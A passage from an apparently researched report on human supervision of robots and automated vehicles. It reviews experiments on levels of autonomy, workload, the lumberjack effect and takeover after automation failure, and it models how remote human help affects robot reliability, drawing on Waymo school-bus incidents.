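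*Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues, 2026) tested more than two levels of autonomy. Thirty healthy adults worked in pairs in a simulated kitchen, each with a wheeled robot arm, and had ten minutes to get the right food and drink to both partners. A participant selected an object by looking at it, then chose between two actions by imagining a movement while electrodes on the scalp recorded brain activity. Clenching the jaw cancelled a wrong choice. In tests on recorded data, the software identified the imagined movement correctly only 59% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

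In *assisted teleoperation*, participants steered the robot with their eyes and chose each object and action. In what the researchers call *shared autonomy*, they looked at a place on a map and the robot drove there, but they still chose the objects and actions. The system didn't blend human and robot commands, so this mode is closer to supervisory control than to shared control. In *full automation*, participants chose only a meal and a drink, and the robot did the rest.

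The level of autonomy clearly affected workload (F(2, 54) = 31.85, p < 0.001). F compares the differences between levels with the remaining variation, and would be near 1 if the level made no difference. The error degrees of freedom, 54, imply that this test used 28 of the 30 participants, and the paper doesn't explain why two are missing. Workload was significantly lower with full automation than with assisted teleoperation (t(27) = 6.39) or shared autonomy (t(27) = 6.19). Shared autonomy and assisted teleoperation did not differ significantly (t(27) = 1.65, p = 0.33).

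That last result is surprising because shared autonomy cut the time people spent giving commands from 250 seconds to 143, and pairs completed the task in 12 of 15 attempts, up from two. The most likely explanation is that the robot took over the driving but left people with the brain commands, which they had said took effort. A study of 28 people could also have missed a modest difference, so the result doesn't show that the two levels were equally demanding.

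Full automation cut command time to 17 seconds, but part of the drop in workload came from giving participants less to decide. The researchers had fixed the menu and the sequence of actions in advance, and participants no longer had to borrow each other's robots to fetch items their own couldn't carry. Pairs completed 10 of 15 attempts, slightly but not significantly fewer than under shared autonomy. Their choice of meal depended entirely on the unreliable brain signal, and Douglas and colleagues acknowledge that letting people choose with their eyes might have changed the comparison.

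### Help that saves no work

A robot can take over an additional stage of a task without reducing the person's workload. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) analysed data from 41 people who each supervised four simulated drones on five-minute missions. The drones flew themselves and photographed soldiers, and either the participant or the drones then labelled each photograph as friendly, enemy or neutral. At the end, the participant had to choose a convoy route without enemies. The drones missed about 8% of targets and, when they did the labelling, mislabelled about 8% of those they found.

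Every participant worked at four levels of autonomy. In the *manual* condition, the person labelled every photograph. With *advice*, the software displayed a suggestion, but the person still had to select a label and confirm it. With *consent*, the software selected the label and the person confirmed or changed it. With *veto*, the software selected and confirmed the label, and the person could correct it afterwards. (This "veto" matches level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's ladder, where the computer acts and then reports, because the person could undo a decision but had no chance to stop it.)

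| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Stress (distress score) | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| People who chose a wrong route | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Consent and veto were both significantly better than manual and advice on performance, stress and workload. Manual and advice did not differ significantly from each other, and neither did consent and veto. There were too few wrong routes to conclude much from them.

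Advice did not help because people still examined each photograph and entered the answer themselves. One participant wrote that "it still feels like manual". Consent differs from advice by little more than a preselected menu item, but workload was almost seven points lower with consent. People had to enter a label only when they disagreed with the preselected one, which happened rarely because the drones were fairly reliable.

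Going from consent to veto meant participants no longer had to look at the photographs, but it lowered the score by only another 1.5 points. They also corrected the smallest share of the drones' labelling mistakes under veto, so any reduction in workload may have come partly from skipping checks that needed doing. Several people disliked having only to review, and Rebensky and colleagues suggest that participants may have stayed stressed because they were still responsible for decisions they hadn't made.

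With shared control, the person and the robot can get in each other's way. *SAPS* (2026) combined people's commands with those of a robot that had already learned its task. In simulation, two ways of combining them lowered workload by about 17 points compared with teleoperation, but a fixed half-and-half blend raised it by about four. One task probably caused the increase, because people had to keep moving against the robot's commands. In a half-and-half blend, equally strong commands in opposite directions cancel out, so the robot doesn't move. On a physical robot, with different tasks, the same blend lowered workload by 15 points.

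*Context-Aware Adaptive Shared Control for Magnetically-Driven Bimanual Dexterous Micromanipulation* (2026) also found that workload depended on the control method, in this case for very fine two-handed work. The overall workload score was 6.73 with manual control, 5.81 with a fixed division of control, 5.04 with switching between person and machine, and 3.23 with a scheme that adapted to the situation. People may also need time to get used to the help. In *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026), people who steered two robot arms unaided reported lower average mental and physical workload on the first task than those with assistance. The paper explains that people who don't notice the balance of control shifting work against the assistant.

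### Who sets the pace

In most of these experiments, people with less to do reported a lower workload or no clear change, and the exceptions came from sharing control with the robot. In *The effect of human autonomy and robot work pace on perceived workload*, Van Dijk, Baltrusch and colleagues (2023) kept the amount of work nearly constant and changed who was in charge of it. Twenty people filled boards with coloured tiles alongside a two-armed factory robot. The person filled one row and the robot filled the other in matching colours. Before placing a tile, the person had to count the letter Ts on its back. Each board had a fixed 90-second slot, so nobody could produce more by hurrying.

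When the person led, they chose which slot to fill next, and the robot copied the colour on the opposite side. When the robot led, it chose the slot and the person had to match it. At the fast pace, the robot worked one tile ahead, while at the slow pace it waited for the person before starting its next tile. The robot's arms moved at the same speed throughout, so the two paces differed only in timing.

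People rated leading as less demanding than following the fast-paced robot on all five scales: mental demand (p < 0.001), physical demand (p = 0.011), time pressure (p = 0.007), effort (p = 0.03) and frustration (p = 0.032). Only mental demand and time pressure remain significant if the usual threshold of 0.05 is divided by five to allow for the five comparisons. Slowing the robot down also significantly reduced these two. People found leading easier even though they worked faster when they led, taking 6.8 seconds per tile instead of 7.5.

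Van Dijk and colleagues explain this with Robert Karasek's 1979 *job demand-control model*, which relates strain at work to the balance between a job's demands and the worker's control over meeting them. Someone who decides when to start the next tile can pause for a second after a difficult count, while someone following a robot finds the next tile already waiting. The same effort may therefore be less of a strain when the worker sets the pace than when the machine does, so taking a small decision away from someone can make their job harder.

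The researchers also discuss another possible explanation. People following the robot had to watch where it put its tile and what colour the tile was, while people leading could ignore the robot because the colours were printed on the board. Leading therefore gave people more control and less to watch, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. People also rated physical demand lower when leading, although the physical work was the same, which suggests that a general feeling about the job affects ratings on more than one scale.

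People don't always value control more than help. Van Dijk and colleagues cite experiments by Gombolay and colleagues and by Schulz and colleagues in which people preferred the more automated robot, and point out that the robot's initiative improved the team's performance in those cases. In the tile task, the person didn't benefit from the robot taking the lead.

If the model applies to remote work with robots, it matters a good deal for the fleets described earlier. Waymo's agents spend very little time on each car, but the cars determine when requests arrive, which resembles following the fast-paced robot. Forty short interruptions might feel worse than an equal number of minutes of steady driving, although a task with tiles on a board is weak evidence for this.

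### From acting to watching

Partly automated cars are the clearest example of what happens when a person switches from acting to watching. The car steers and controls its speed, while the driver must supervise it constantly and be ready to take over. Vasta and Biondi pooled 41 studies, with 1,482 participants, that compared partly automated driving with ordinary driving. Their effect sizes are standardised, with 0.2 being small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, and a negative number means *more* of what was measured under automation.

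| Outcome | Effect size | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | 0.039 (not significant) | −0.076 to 0.154 |
| Looking away from the road and other driving-related areas | −0.513 | −0.733 to −0.294 |
| Other activities, such as using a phone | −0.281 | −0.513 to −0.050 |

On average, handing over the steering and pedals made no detectable difference to workload, but drivers looked away noticeably more. Results varied widely among the questionnaire studies, some of which found more workload under automation and some less. A meta-analysis of 18 experiments on automation in general likewise found only a weak tendency for workload ratings to fall as the degree of automation rose.

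Vasta and Biondi argue that drivers regulate their own workload. When driving becomes too easy, they get bored and look for something else to do. On this view, automation does free some capacity, but drivers use it for other things. Vasta and Biondi's breakdown of the questionnaire results fits this view. In studies that gave drivers an extra task during both ordinary and automated driving, people rated ordinary driving as more demanding (0.578). Without an extra task, there was no significant difference (0.059).

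Supervising a machine may itself be hard work, in which case drivers would have less spare capacity than it seems. On tests such as the Detection Response Task, people did slightly worse under automation (−0.132), which would normally indicate a higher workload. But boredom could produce the same result, so these data can't show which is the cause. A driver could also experience both on one journey, bored on an empty motorway and strained in roadworks.

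The finding about glances is the most secure of the three, because Vasta and Biondi found no sign of publication bias in it, whereas they did for workload and other activities. The result for other activities came mainly from three samples in driving simulators, where the effect was large (−0.756). On real roads it was small and not significant (−0.109), but this may understate the effect in everyday driving, since many of the drivers had a researcher in the car or weren't allowed to use their phones. Experience probably matters too, because in two of the studies only drivers used to the automation did more of these activities when it was on.

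An earlier review found a much bigger drop in workload. In *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload*, De Winter, Happee and colleagues (2014) averaged drivers' ratings of their own workload from 32 studies. The averages were 43.5% for manual driving, 38.6% with cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead, and 22.7% when the car handled both speed and steering. Drivers whose cars handled both also completed 2.6 times as many tasks on an in-car screen as manual drivers did. According to Vasta and Biondi, that review relied mostly on simulators and included cars that didn't need constant supervision. Much of the difference between the two reviews could come from whether drivers had to supervise the car constantly.

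People controlling robots also still have to watch them when automation takes over the manual control. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), people guided a swarm of small robots using a helper robot with ready-made herding movements. Workload was 9.66 on a 21-point scale, compared with 11.87 for direct teleoperation. The improvement was statistically clear but not huge, and according to the paper, people still had to monitor the shape of the flock and time each change of command.

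### Where the work goes

As a rough test, autonomy has removed work if the person no longer has to watch the robot continuously. Someone who orders lunch from the fully automated kitchen robot can do something else unless it brings the wrong dish, but a driver in a partly automated car has to keep watching. Woowa Brothers removed work in this sense when it stopped having its operators in Seoul watch every robot continuously. Autonomy removes the most work when it takes over the part people find hard and doesn't require them to stay alert for problems.

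More autonomy turns work into monitoring when the person remains responsible for mistakes that the robot can't detect. The drones' operators knew that about one label in ten would be wrong, but had no signal to show which ones. They could check every label, which takes effort, or accept lower accuracy. Better software makes each check less likely to find a mistake, but it doesn't make the check shorter. The person can check less without missing more mistakes only if the robot reliably signals when its output is uncertain.

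Work also moves to people whose workload nobody measured. For the kitchen robots, people had to operate a simulated arm with a gamepad to record 560 demonstrations, 70 for each of eight movements, before any participant started. When a robot failed to pick something up, the simulation put the object back. In a real kitchen, if a robot drops a bowl of pasta, somebody has to clean it up, and if the user is paralysed, that will be a carer.

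## What happens to performance when the automation fails?

Someone who supervises a reliable robot may do almost none of its task for weeks and then have to do all of it at a few seconds' notice. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have worried about this for decades. A higher degree of automation improves routine performance, but it may also make performance worse after a failure because people are less able to take over. Researchers call this trade-off the *lumberjack effect*, after the saying that the taller the tree, the harder it falls.

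### How a takeover goes wrong

Suppose an operator supervises a delivery robot at road crossings. In the first week, the operator checks the video for traffic at every crossing. After the robot chooses well hundreds of times in a row, the operator checks less often and attends to other things, which is a reasonable use of time. But the operator then knows less about what is happening around the robot.

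Situation awareness may drop even if the operator keeps watching, because the robot now decides when to cross. People remember things better when they produce them themselves, which psychologists call the generation effect, so an operator who picks each gap in the traffic probably knows more about the cars than one who only watches the robot pick it. Over months, the operator also gets out of practice with the controls.

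When a sensor fails and the robot drives into the road at the wrong moment, the operator has to notice, work out where the cars are, decide whether the robot should stop, reverse or hurry across, and then steer it. An operator who has been watching less closely is slower to notice. Poor situation awareness makes the decision slower and more likely to be wrong, and lack of practice makes the steering worse.

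In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave people the rest, including the emergencies. People therefore get the hardest part of the job and very little practice at it. In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this with a navigation task in which a computer took over varying amounts of the decision. When the computer failed, people who had relied on more automation took longer to decide, and their situation awareness had been lower. In 2017, Endsley called the general problem the *automation conundrum*: the more automated and reliable a system is, the less likely its operators are to know what is going on and be able to take over.

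Better automation can still do less harm overall, despite the conundrum. If failures become ten times rarer and the operator becomes twice as likely to miss each one, missed failures still fall by 80%. But a company can't assume its operators will catch the same share of failures in a very reliable robot as they did in an unreliable prototype.

The loss of awareness is not inevitable either. Automation frees attention, which a person supervising one robot might use to watch the surroundings more closely. But companies automate robots largely so that one person can supervise more of them, so in a fleet the spare attention will normally go to other robots.

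### Eighteen experiments

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers gave effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by each outcome, such as performance after a failure. Conditions that did not differ significantly got the same rank.

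They then calculated *Kendall's tau*, which measures how well two rankings agree. It takes every pair of conditions and counts the pairs in which the condition with more automation ranks higher on the outcome (C) and the pairs in which it ranks lower (D). Without ties, the formula is:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Three degrees of automation make three pairs. If performance after a failure gets worse with each step up in automation, all three pairs disagree, and tau is (0 − 3) / 3 = −1. If two pairs agree and one disagrees, tau is (2 − 1) / 3, or about +0.33. A tau of zero means performance tends neither to improve nor to worsen as automation increases. Onnasch and colleagues averaged the taus across experiments, giving each experiment equal weight regardless of its size.

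| Outcome as the degree of automation rises | Experiments | Average tau | Reported p-value (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.509 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after the automation fails | 9 | −0.337 | 0.031 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 | 0.049 |
| Rated workload | 12 | −0.242 | 0.056 |

More automation clearly helps with routine work, but it is less certain that it worsens performance after a failure or reduces situation awareness. Of the nine experiments that measured performance after a failure, five found that it got worse with more automation, three found little or no relation, and one found that it improved. For situation awareness, five experiments found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain. The statistical tests were one-sided, meaning they looked only for an effect in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would double the p-values,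 and neither effect would then be significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper reports a drop in workload that falls just short of significance, but the p-value it gives appears to be a mistake. The t statistic, −1.284 from 12 experiments, corresponds to a one-sided p-value of about 0.11. The evidence that more automation lowers workload is therefore weaker than the paper suggests, which fits the mixed results of the workload experiments described earlier.

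Tau measures only how consistently an outcome rises or falls, not by how much. A failure that delays people by half a second can produce the same value as one that delays them by half a minute. The result for situation awareness is also partly circular. Some experiments asked people directly what was going on, but in others Onnasch and colleagues inferred a loss of awareness from people's mistakes, such as following wrong advice from the machine. A link between poor awareness and mistakes is unsurprising when the mistakes are themselves the evidence of poor awareness.

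### From information to action

The most useful claim for designers is Onnasch and colleagues' proposal that performance during automation failures starts to suffer when automation moves from helping people understand a situation (acquiring and analysing information) to choosing or carrying out an action. A robot would pass this boundary if, instead of only outlining approaching cars on the operator's screen, it decided when to cross the road.

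Six of the experiments compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also helps choose actions. Their average correlation (Kendall's tau) between degree of automation and performance was +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a failure, far worse than the −0.337 after a failure across all the experiments. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that people should keep at least some part in choosing and carrying out actions where it is important that they can take over from the automation.

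The explanation is plausible, since choosing actions would keep a person aware of the situation. But the figure of −0.90 comes from only two experiments, with taus of −0.816 and −1, because the other four did not measure performance after a failure. The same three researchers ran both, and two of them also co-wrote the meta-analysis. Without these two, the average for the remaining seven experiments that measured performance after a failure would be only about −0.17. The boundary is a reasonable guess about where the risk rises, but two experiments are too few to establish it as a general rule.

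### A robot arm in space

Most of this research concerns aircraft, air traffic control and industrial plants, but one of the 18 experiments used a robot. In *Stages and Levels of Automation in Support of Space Teleoperations* (2014), Li, Wickens and colleagues had 36 people act as space mission specialists and move a simulated robot arm from place to place. One kind of automation recommended which camera to use, and another helped control the arm's path. Both came in versions that supported earlier or later stages of the task. For example, an earlier-stage version can show how far the arm has strayed from its path and leave the person to correct it, while a later-stage version uses an autopilot to move the arm.

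When the automation was reliable, each later stage improved performance and lowered workload. In some scenarios, however, either the path control or a separate hazard-avoidance system failed, and then people with later-stage automation did much worse. The meta-analysis included this experiment before it was published. Of all the studies in the meta-analysis, the experiment had the strongest relation between more automation and lower situation awareness.

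Li and colleagues recommended a medium stage of automation, which helps in routine work and avoids the worst outcomes after a failure. Onnasch and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the robot-arm experiment, doubted that any such rule holds in general. In their results, each increase in automation seemed to bring some extra risk.

The best level of automation therefore depends on how often it fails and how much harm the failures do. Suppose that automatic path control saves 30 seconds per movement and fails once in 1,000 movements. When it fails, the operator is five percentage points more likely to hit something than with less automation. Over 20,000 movements, the extra automation saves about 167 hours and causes, on average, one additional collision. That would probably be worthwhile for an arm that sorts parcels, but it would be far too dangerous for one that works beside an astronaut.

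### Professional crews in a nuclear control room

Students learn an experimental task in an hour or two, whereas professionals may have years of experience to fall back on when automation fails. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear plants, pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Of those four, only Metzger and Parasuraman's 2005 study of air traffic controllers measured performance after a failure. Its tau was zero, although the 20 controllers tended to do better by hand than with an aid that had become unreliable. The difference wasn't significant (p = 0.14), and the meta-analysis treats any such result as a tie.

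Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, reported an experiment in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. Eight licensed crews of three tested the system that relieves excess pressure. Each crew worked without automation and with three degrees of it, in which a computer helped them follow the written procedure by doing more or less of the work. During each test, a different valve stuck open, and the crew had to realise that they could close another valve to block it. Later in the scenario, a disturbance and then an automatic shutdown of the reactor brought the pressure system back into use, so the stuck valve kept causing trouble.

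More automation had no detectable effect on workload or on how well the crews dealt with the fault. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be careful about applying the idea to complex work.

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020; "DOA" means degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues raised five objections. The first was that the wrong thing had failed, a valve in the plant rather than the computer that helped with the procedure. A fault-management aid that keeps working could well make people better at managing faults.

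The same distinction applies to robots. A delivery robot that stops because a fallen tree blocks the pavement has working software, and its operator can see what is wrong. But if the robot misestimates the speed of a car, the operator has to notice the mistake without help from the software. The nuclear experiment is more like the first case, so it provides little evidence about errors that the automation does not report.

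Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the stuck valve did stop the automation from going on to the next step of the procedure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), they used three aviation safety events to argue more broadly that researchers often define failure too narrowly. In some accidents, the software works as designed but acts on false information from a sensor. Endsley, who otherwise defends the lumberjack effect, accepts that the stuck valve represents many real failures. Experiments rarely include such cases. Kanaan and Donmez reviewed 164 studies of automated driving and found only two that used a fault arising from how the system's parts work together. It seems fair to call the stuck valve an automation failure, but it is a different kind from the ones that produced the trade-off in the laboratory.

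Another objection, which is harder to answer, is that the experiment did not measure routine performance. It therefore could not show whether the crews gained anything from automation on an ordinary day, and it can't rule out a trade-off between routine performance and performance when the automation fails.

Wickens and colleagues also questioned the measure of awareness. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various readings from the plant had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. But an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The operators had also had time by then to work out what had happened, which they might not have known during the scenario. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that repeatedly stopping a realistic simulation to ask questions would have disturbed the work, and that the meta-analysis had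 itself accepted indirect measures of awareness. Both points are reasonable, but they don't show that the crews knew the state of the plant better when the automation failed.

The experiment also had only eight crews, so it could easily have missed a real difference. To address this, Jamieson and Skraaning added data from two more scenarios. They calculated that the larger analysis had a 94% chance of detecting an effect, though that figure depends on the size of the effect they were looking for. They again found no significant effect of automation on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). This largely resolves the concern about sample size, unless the real effect is small.

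Finally, the crews themselves thought that automation made things harder. Jamieson and Skraaning's slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), report that the operators' ratings of out-of-the-loop problems differed significantly between degrees of automation (F(3, 63) = 5.12), in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts. Wickens and colleagues wanted to give these ratings more weight, while Jamieson and Skraaning suggested that they might reflect unfamiliar equipment or a dislike of automation. The operators may also have sensed a risk that didn't affect their results because they were skilled enough to handle it. Researchers would need a failure serious enough to test that skill to choose between these explanations.

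Jamieson and Skraaning replied to the five objections in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and stood by their sceptical conclusion. Their slides describe an earlier experiment that may be harder to reconcile with the lumberjack effect than the one that was criticised. It measured routine performance, which improved with automated procedures (F(2, 10) = 6.80), and found no effect on situation awareness, workload or performance after a failure. But the degrees of freedom imply very few participants, and most were engineers rather than licensed operators. They also worked alone. In a third study, the automation took a simulated reactor from a cold start to half power while operators handled the automation's failures. Experts reviewed 17 occasions when the operators were probably out of the loop, and the researchers concluded that the expected loss of performance did not occur.

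Accident records suggest the opposite. In 58% of the 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents that Endsley reviewed, people were out of the loop or had lost situation awareness. These were experienced pilots doing real work, so the problem is not confined to students in laboratories. But a list of accidents leaves out the failures that pilots handled well, and it can't show whether the pilots in the accidents would have coped better with less automation.

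On balance, the lumberjack effect is a real risk, but it doesn't always occur. In simple tasks with newly trained people, more automation usually improves routine performance but often makes people worse at taking over when it fails. The experiments on professionals are too few and too small to show how much worse their takeovers become, or whether good training and equipment can prevent the problem. Many robot operators are probably more like the students than the nuclear crews, because their training is shorter and they often work alone.

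### Newer experiments on taking over

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, tested a much larger group of 204 students, who managed simulated air traffic and had to keep aircraft from getting too close together. For half the students, the automation highlighted every pair of aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude, and the student decided whether the two would conflict and moved one if necessary. For the other half, the automation resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. In both groups, the automation handled 24 of 30 conflicts correctly and missed six.

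When the automation missed a conflict, students with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve it than those with the lower degree, a moderate effect (d = 0.46). Both groups resolved about the same number of missed conflicts. How much the delay matters depends on the task. An air traffic controller may have minutes to spare, but a delivery robot could cross a road in 12 seconds.

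The experiment measured neither situation awareness nor routine success at preventing conflicts, so it supports only one part of the trade-off. Every three minutes, the students rated their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. The odds that a student resolved a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75 for each point their workload rose above their own average, and by a factor of 1.4 for each point their fatigue did. These students had trouble when they had too much to do, which casts some doubt on the popular explanation that takeovers are slow because automation leaves people with too little to do and their minds wander.

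Such ratings cannot yet reliably predict when a person is unfit to take over, though some designers would like software to use them that way. In an earlier experiment with the same high degree of automation, Griffiths and colleagues found that a rise in a student's trust predicted slower takeovers and that workload made no difference. The new experiment found an effect of workload in that condition but none of trust. The finding that takeovers are slower with more automation is more secure.

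Researchers at the same university, the University of Western Australia, also studied what happens when people have both kinds of automation at once. In an experiment published in 2025, 192 participants did a similar air traffic task in which the automation failed only once. The results below are relative to people who had only the conflict-resolving automation and for whom it failed.

| Automation available | What failed | Difference in missed failures |
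|---|---|---|
| Highlighting and resolving | Resolving only | 8 percentage points fewer |
| Highlighting and resolving | Both | 15 percentage points more |
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 percentage points more |

When the highlighting still worked, people also detected the failure 23.6 seconds sooner. The highlights drew attention to aircraft that the other system should have moved, so a simpler aid can help people notice when a more complex one fails.

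But people did worst when they had only highlighting and it failed. The lumberjack effect would lead us to expect the opposite, because highlighting is the lower degree of automation. The researchers suggest that people relied on the highlights to decide where to look. If so, they would not have looked at a pair of aircraft that wasn't highlighted. The same could happen to a robot operator whose screen outlines pedestrians. The operator makes every decision about when to move, but may not see a pedestrian the software has missed.

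The two air traffic experiments seem to disagree about the lower degree of automation. One likely reason is that the highlighting missed six conflicts in Griffiths and colleagues' experiment, so people learned to look for others, whereas the single failure in the other experiment came as a surprise. People often miss the first failure of an automated system and get better at detecting later ones. Failures of real robots may be more like the single failure, since companies try to put robots on the street only when mistakes are rare. But most experiments place failures at random, while an operator with some experience learns that a particular robot struggles in low sun or heavy rain and can watch it more closely then.

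The degree of automation therefore only partly predicts how badly a takeover will go. The outcome also depends on what people have stopped checking, and even simple automation can make them stop checking something important. Designers can at least ensure that a check doesn't depend on the same parts as the system it checks. If one faulty camera feeds both the robot's decisions and the outlines on the operator's screen, a pedestrian the robot misses won't be outlined either.

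### Skills that fade over years

These experiments can show how people's awareness changes over a few hours, but not whether their skills fade over years, because a student who learned the task that morning has had no time to forget it. Most of the evidence on fading skills comes from pilots, who have worked with reliable automation for far longer than robot operators.

Britain's Civil Aviation Authority reviewed research and incident data in *Flight Crew Reliance on Automation* (2004) and concluded that crews of highly automated aircraft lose manual flying skills, and that dependence on automation leads them to accept what the aircraft is doing without proper monitoring. The Flight Safety Foundation reports a survey in which 33% of 105 responses described the loss of traditional flying skills as a significant issue in daily work. One pilot described depending more on the automation as hand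 flying decreased. These answers show that many pilots are concerned, but they don't measure how much skill pilots have lost.

The loss of skill could also reinforce itself, because a pilot who feels rusty has a reason to leave the autopilot on and so gets even less practice. New pilots who train mainly on automated aircraft may never acquire the skill at all, and would then have no experience of manual flying to make up for poor situation awareness.

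Remote robot operators could reach this point much sooner than pilots did, because some of them seldom control a robot directly. Waymo's team for moving stopped cars off fast roads, for example, had controlled cars directly only in training. Its members have to rely entirely on that training in their first real case, which may involve traffic, a frightened passenger and a poor video connection. Regular simulator practice would help, particularly if it included unexpected failures. But the hours spent practising are part of the human effort a fleet requires, even though the robots are driving themselves at the time.

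## When does human help make a robot more reliable?

Remote assistance avoids part of the problem with taking over after long monitoring, because a person who helps only when the robot asks doesn't have to stay alert for hours in case it fails. But the robot may not ask when it should, the answer may come too late, or the person may be wrong. Whether help makes the robot more reliable depends on how often each of these failures occurs.

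### The joint reliability formula

Suppose a delivery robot asks for help with a share *q* of its road crossings and handles the rest alone. It succeeds with probability *r* at the crossings it handles alone, and the helper is right with probability *h* about the others. Joint reliability is then:

R = (1 − q)r + qh

Without a helper, the robot must make the difficult crossings by itself. If it succeeds at those with probability *u*, its reliability is (1 − q)r + qu. Help changes reliability by q(h − u), so it makes the robot more reliable only if h is greater than u.

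For example, a robot might ask a human about 5% of crossings (q = 0.05). It might succeed at 99.9% of the crossings it doesn't ask about (r = 0.999), and at 90% of the others if it had no help (u = 0.90).

| Who decides the difficult crossings | Calculation | Reliability | Failures per 100,000 crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot | 0.95 × 0.999 + 0.05 × 0.90 | 0.994 | 595 |
| A helper who is right 98% of the time | 0.95 × 0.999 + 0.05 × 0.98 | 0.998 | 195 |
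| A helper who is right 85% of the time | 0.95 × 0.999 + 0.05 × 0.85 | 0.992 | 845 |

The better helper prevents two thirds of the failures, while the worse one adds 250.

On the hardest crossings, the better helper is right 98% of the time, while the robot is right only 90% of the time. The robot's 99.4% accuracy by itself is for all crossings, so it isn't comparable with the helper's 98%.

Human help can make a robot less reliable if the robot asks about easy cases. If the robot would get 99.5% of them right on its own, a helper who is right 98% of the time makes the results slightly worse. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, its cars sometimes ask for help when they could confidently continue without it. The answer is useful then if the car treats it as extra evidence, but it could do harm if it replaces the car's own judgement.

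### Failures the robot doesn't notice

Even a perfect helper would leave 95 failures per 100,000 crossings in this example, because they happen at crossings where the robot doesn't ask. A robot that is worse at detecting its own difficulties benefits less from the same helper. Suppose it is just as reliable overall without help, but asks about only 1% of crossings and would get 90% of those right on its own. The better helper then prevents 80 failures per 100,000 instead of 400. Asking more often might catch more failures, but it would also take more of the helper's time and include more crossings that the robot would have got right.

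Waymo's cars had a fault of this kind in the autumn of 2025, which the company described in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus sometimes drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. The software includes features that keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After an update changed how it predicted the behavior of other road users, the software sometimes treated the car as blocking the bus and moved it.

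The filing doesn't mention remote agents. If the software had determined that the car should go, nothing would have prompted it to request their help. Human help came later, from Waymo's engineers, who noticed that its cars were passing school buses more often, found the cause and updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

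Other failures happen too fast for the robot to ask a person for help. In January 2026, a Waymo car that had been travelling at 17 mph braked but hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child reported minor injuries. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, a remote agent in Michigan then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. This help was useful, but it could only affect what happened after the collision. Waymo says in its letter that it doesn't design remote assistance to avoid collisions in real time.

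### Late answers and bad advice

The formula also assumes that the helper answers in time. Suppose this happens with probability *a*, and that otherwise the robot does something by default, such as staying where it is, which turns out well with probability *w*. The *h* in the formula then becomes:

ah + (1 − a)w

Take the helper who is right 98% of the time, and suppose the default works 70% of the time. If 90% of answers arrive in time, the effective value is 0.952, which is better than the robot's 0.90. If only half do, it falls to 0.84, and the pair fails 895 times per 100,000 crossings, compared with 595 for the robot alone. Help improves reliability only if more than about 71% of answers arrive in time. The same helper can therefore make the robot more reliable in quiet periods but less reliable in an emergency, when fewer answers may arrive in time.

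The value of *w* depends on where the robot waits, and is much lower on a tram line than on a wide pavement.

A robot that can reject bad advice can benefit from a less reliable helper. Suppose the helper is right 85% of the time, and the robot rejects 60% of the wrong answers and then makes the right decision in 90% of those cases. The helper's effective reliability is then 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.931, which is enough to make the help worthwhile. This assumes that the robot never rejects good advice; rejecting some would reduce the gain. It also assumes that the robot has some way to tell that advice is wrong, although it may have asked because it lacked the information to decide.

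### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car approached a school bus that had stopped to pick up children on the other side of a road in Austin, Texas. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an NTSB report, describes the incident.

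The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, but it didn't hit anyone.

Human help may have caused the failure in this case. The car had stopped correctly, and it might have waited until the bus left if the agent hadn't answered. But the NTSB doesn't say what the car would have done without an answer.

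Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them after the Waymo stopped and before the agent replied. The agent may have seen the moving traffic and concluded that the bus wasn't loading, though this is a guess. The case shows that people aren't always reliable judges of school buses, even when they are there and can see the lights directly.

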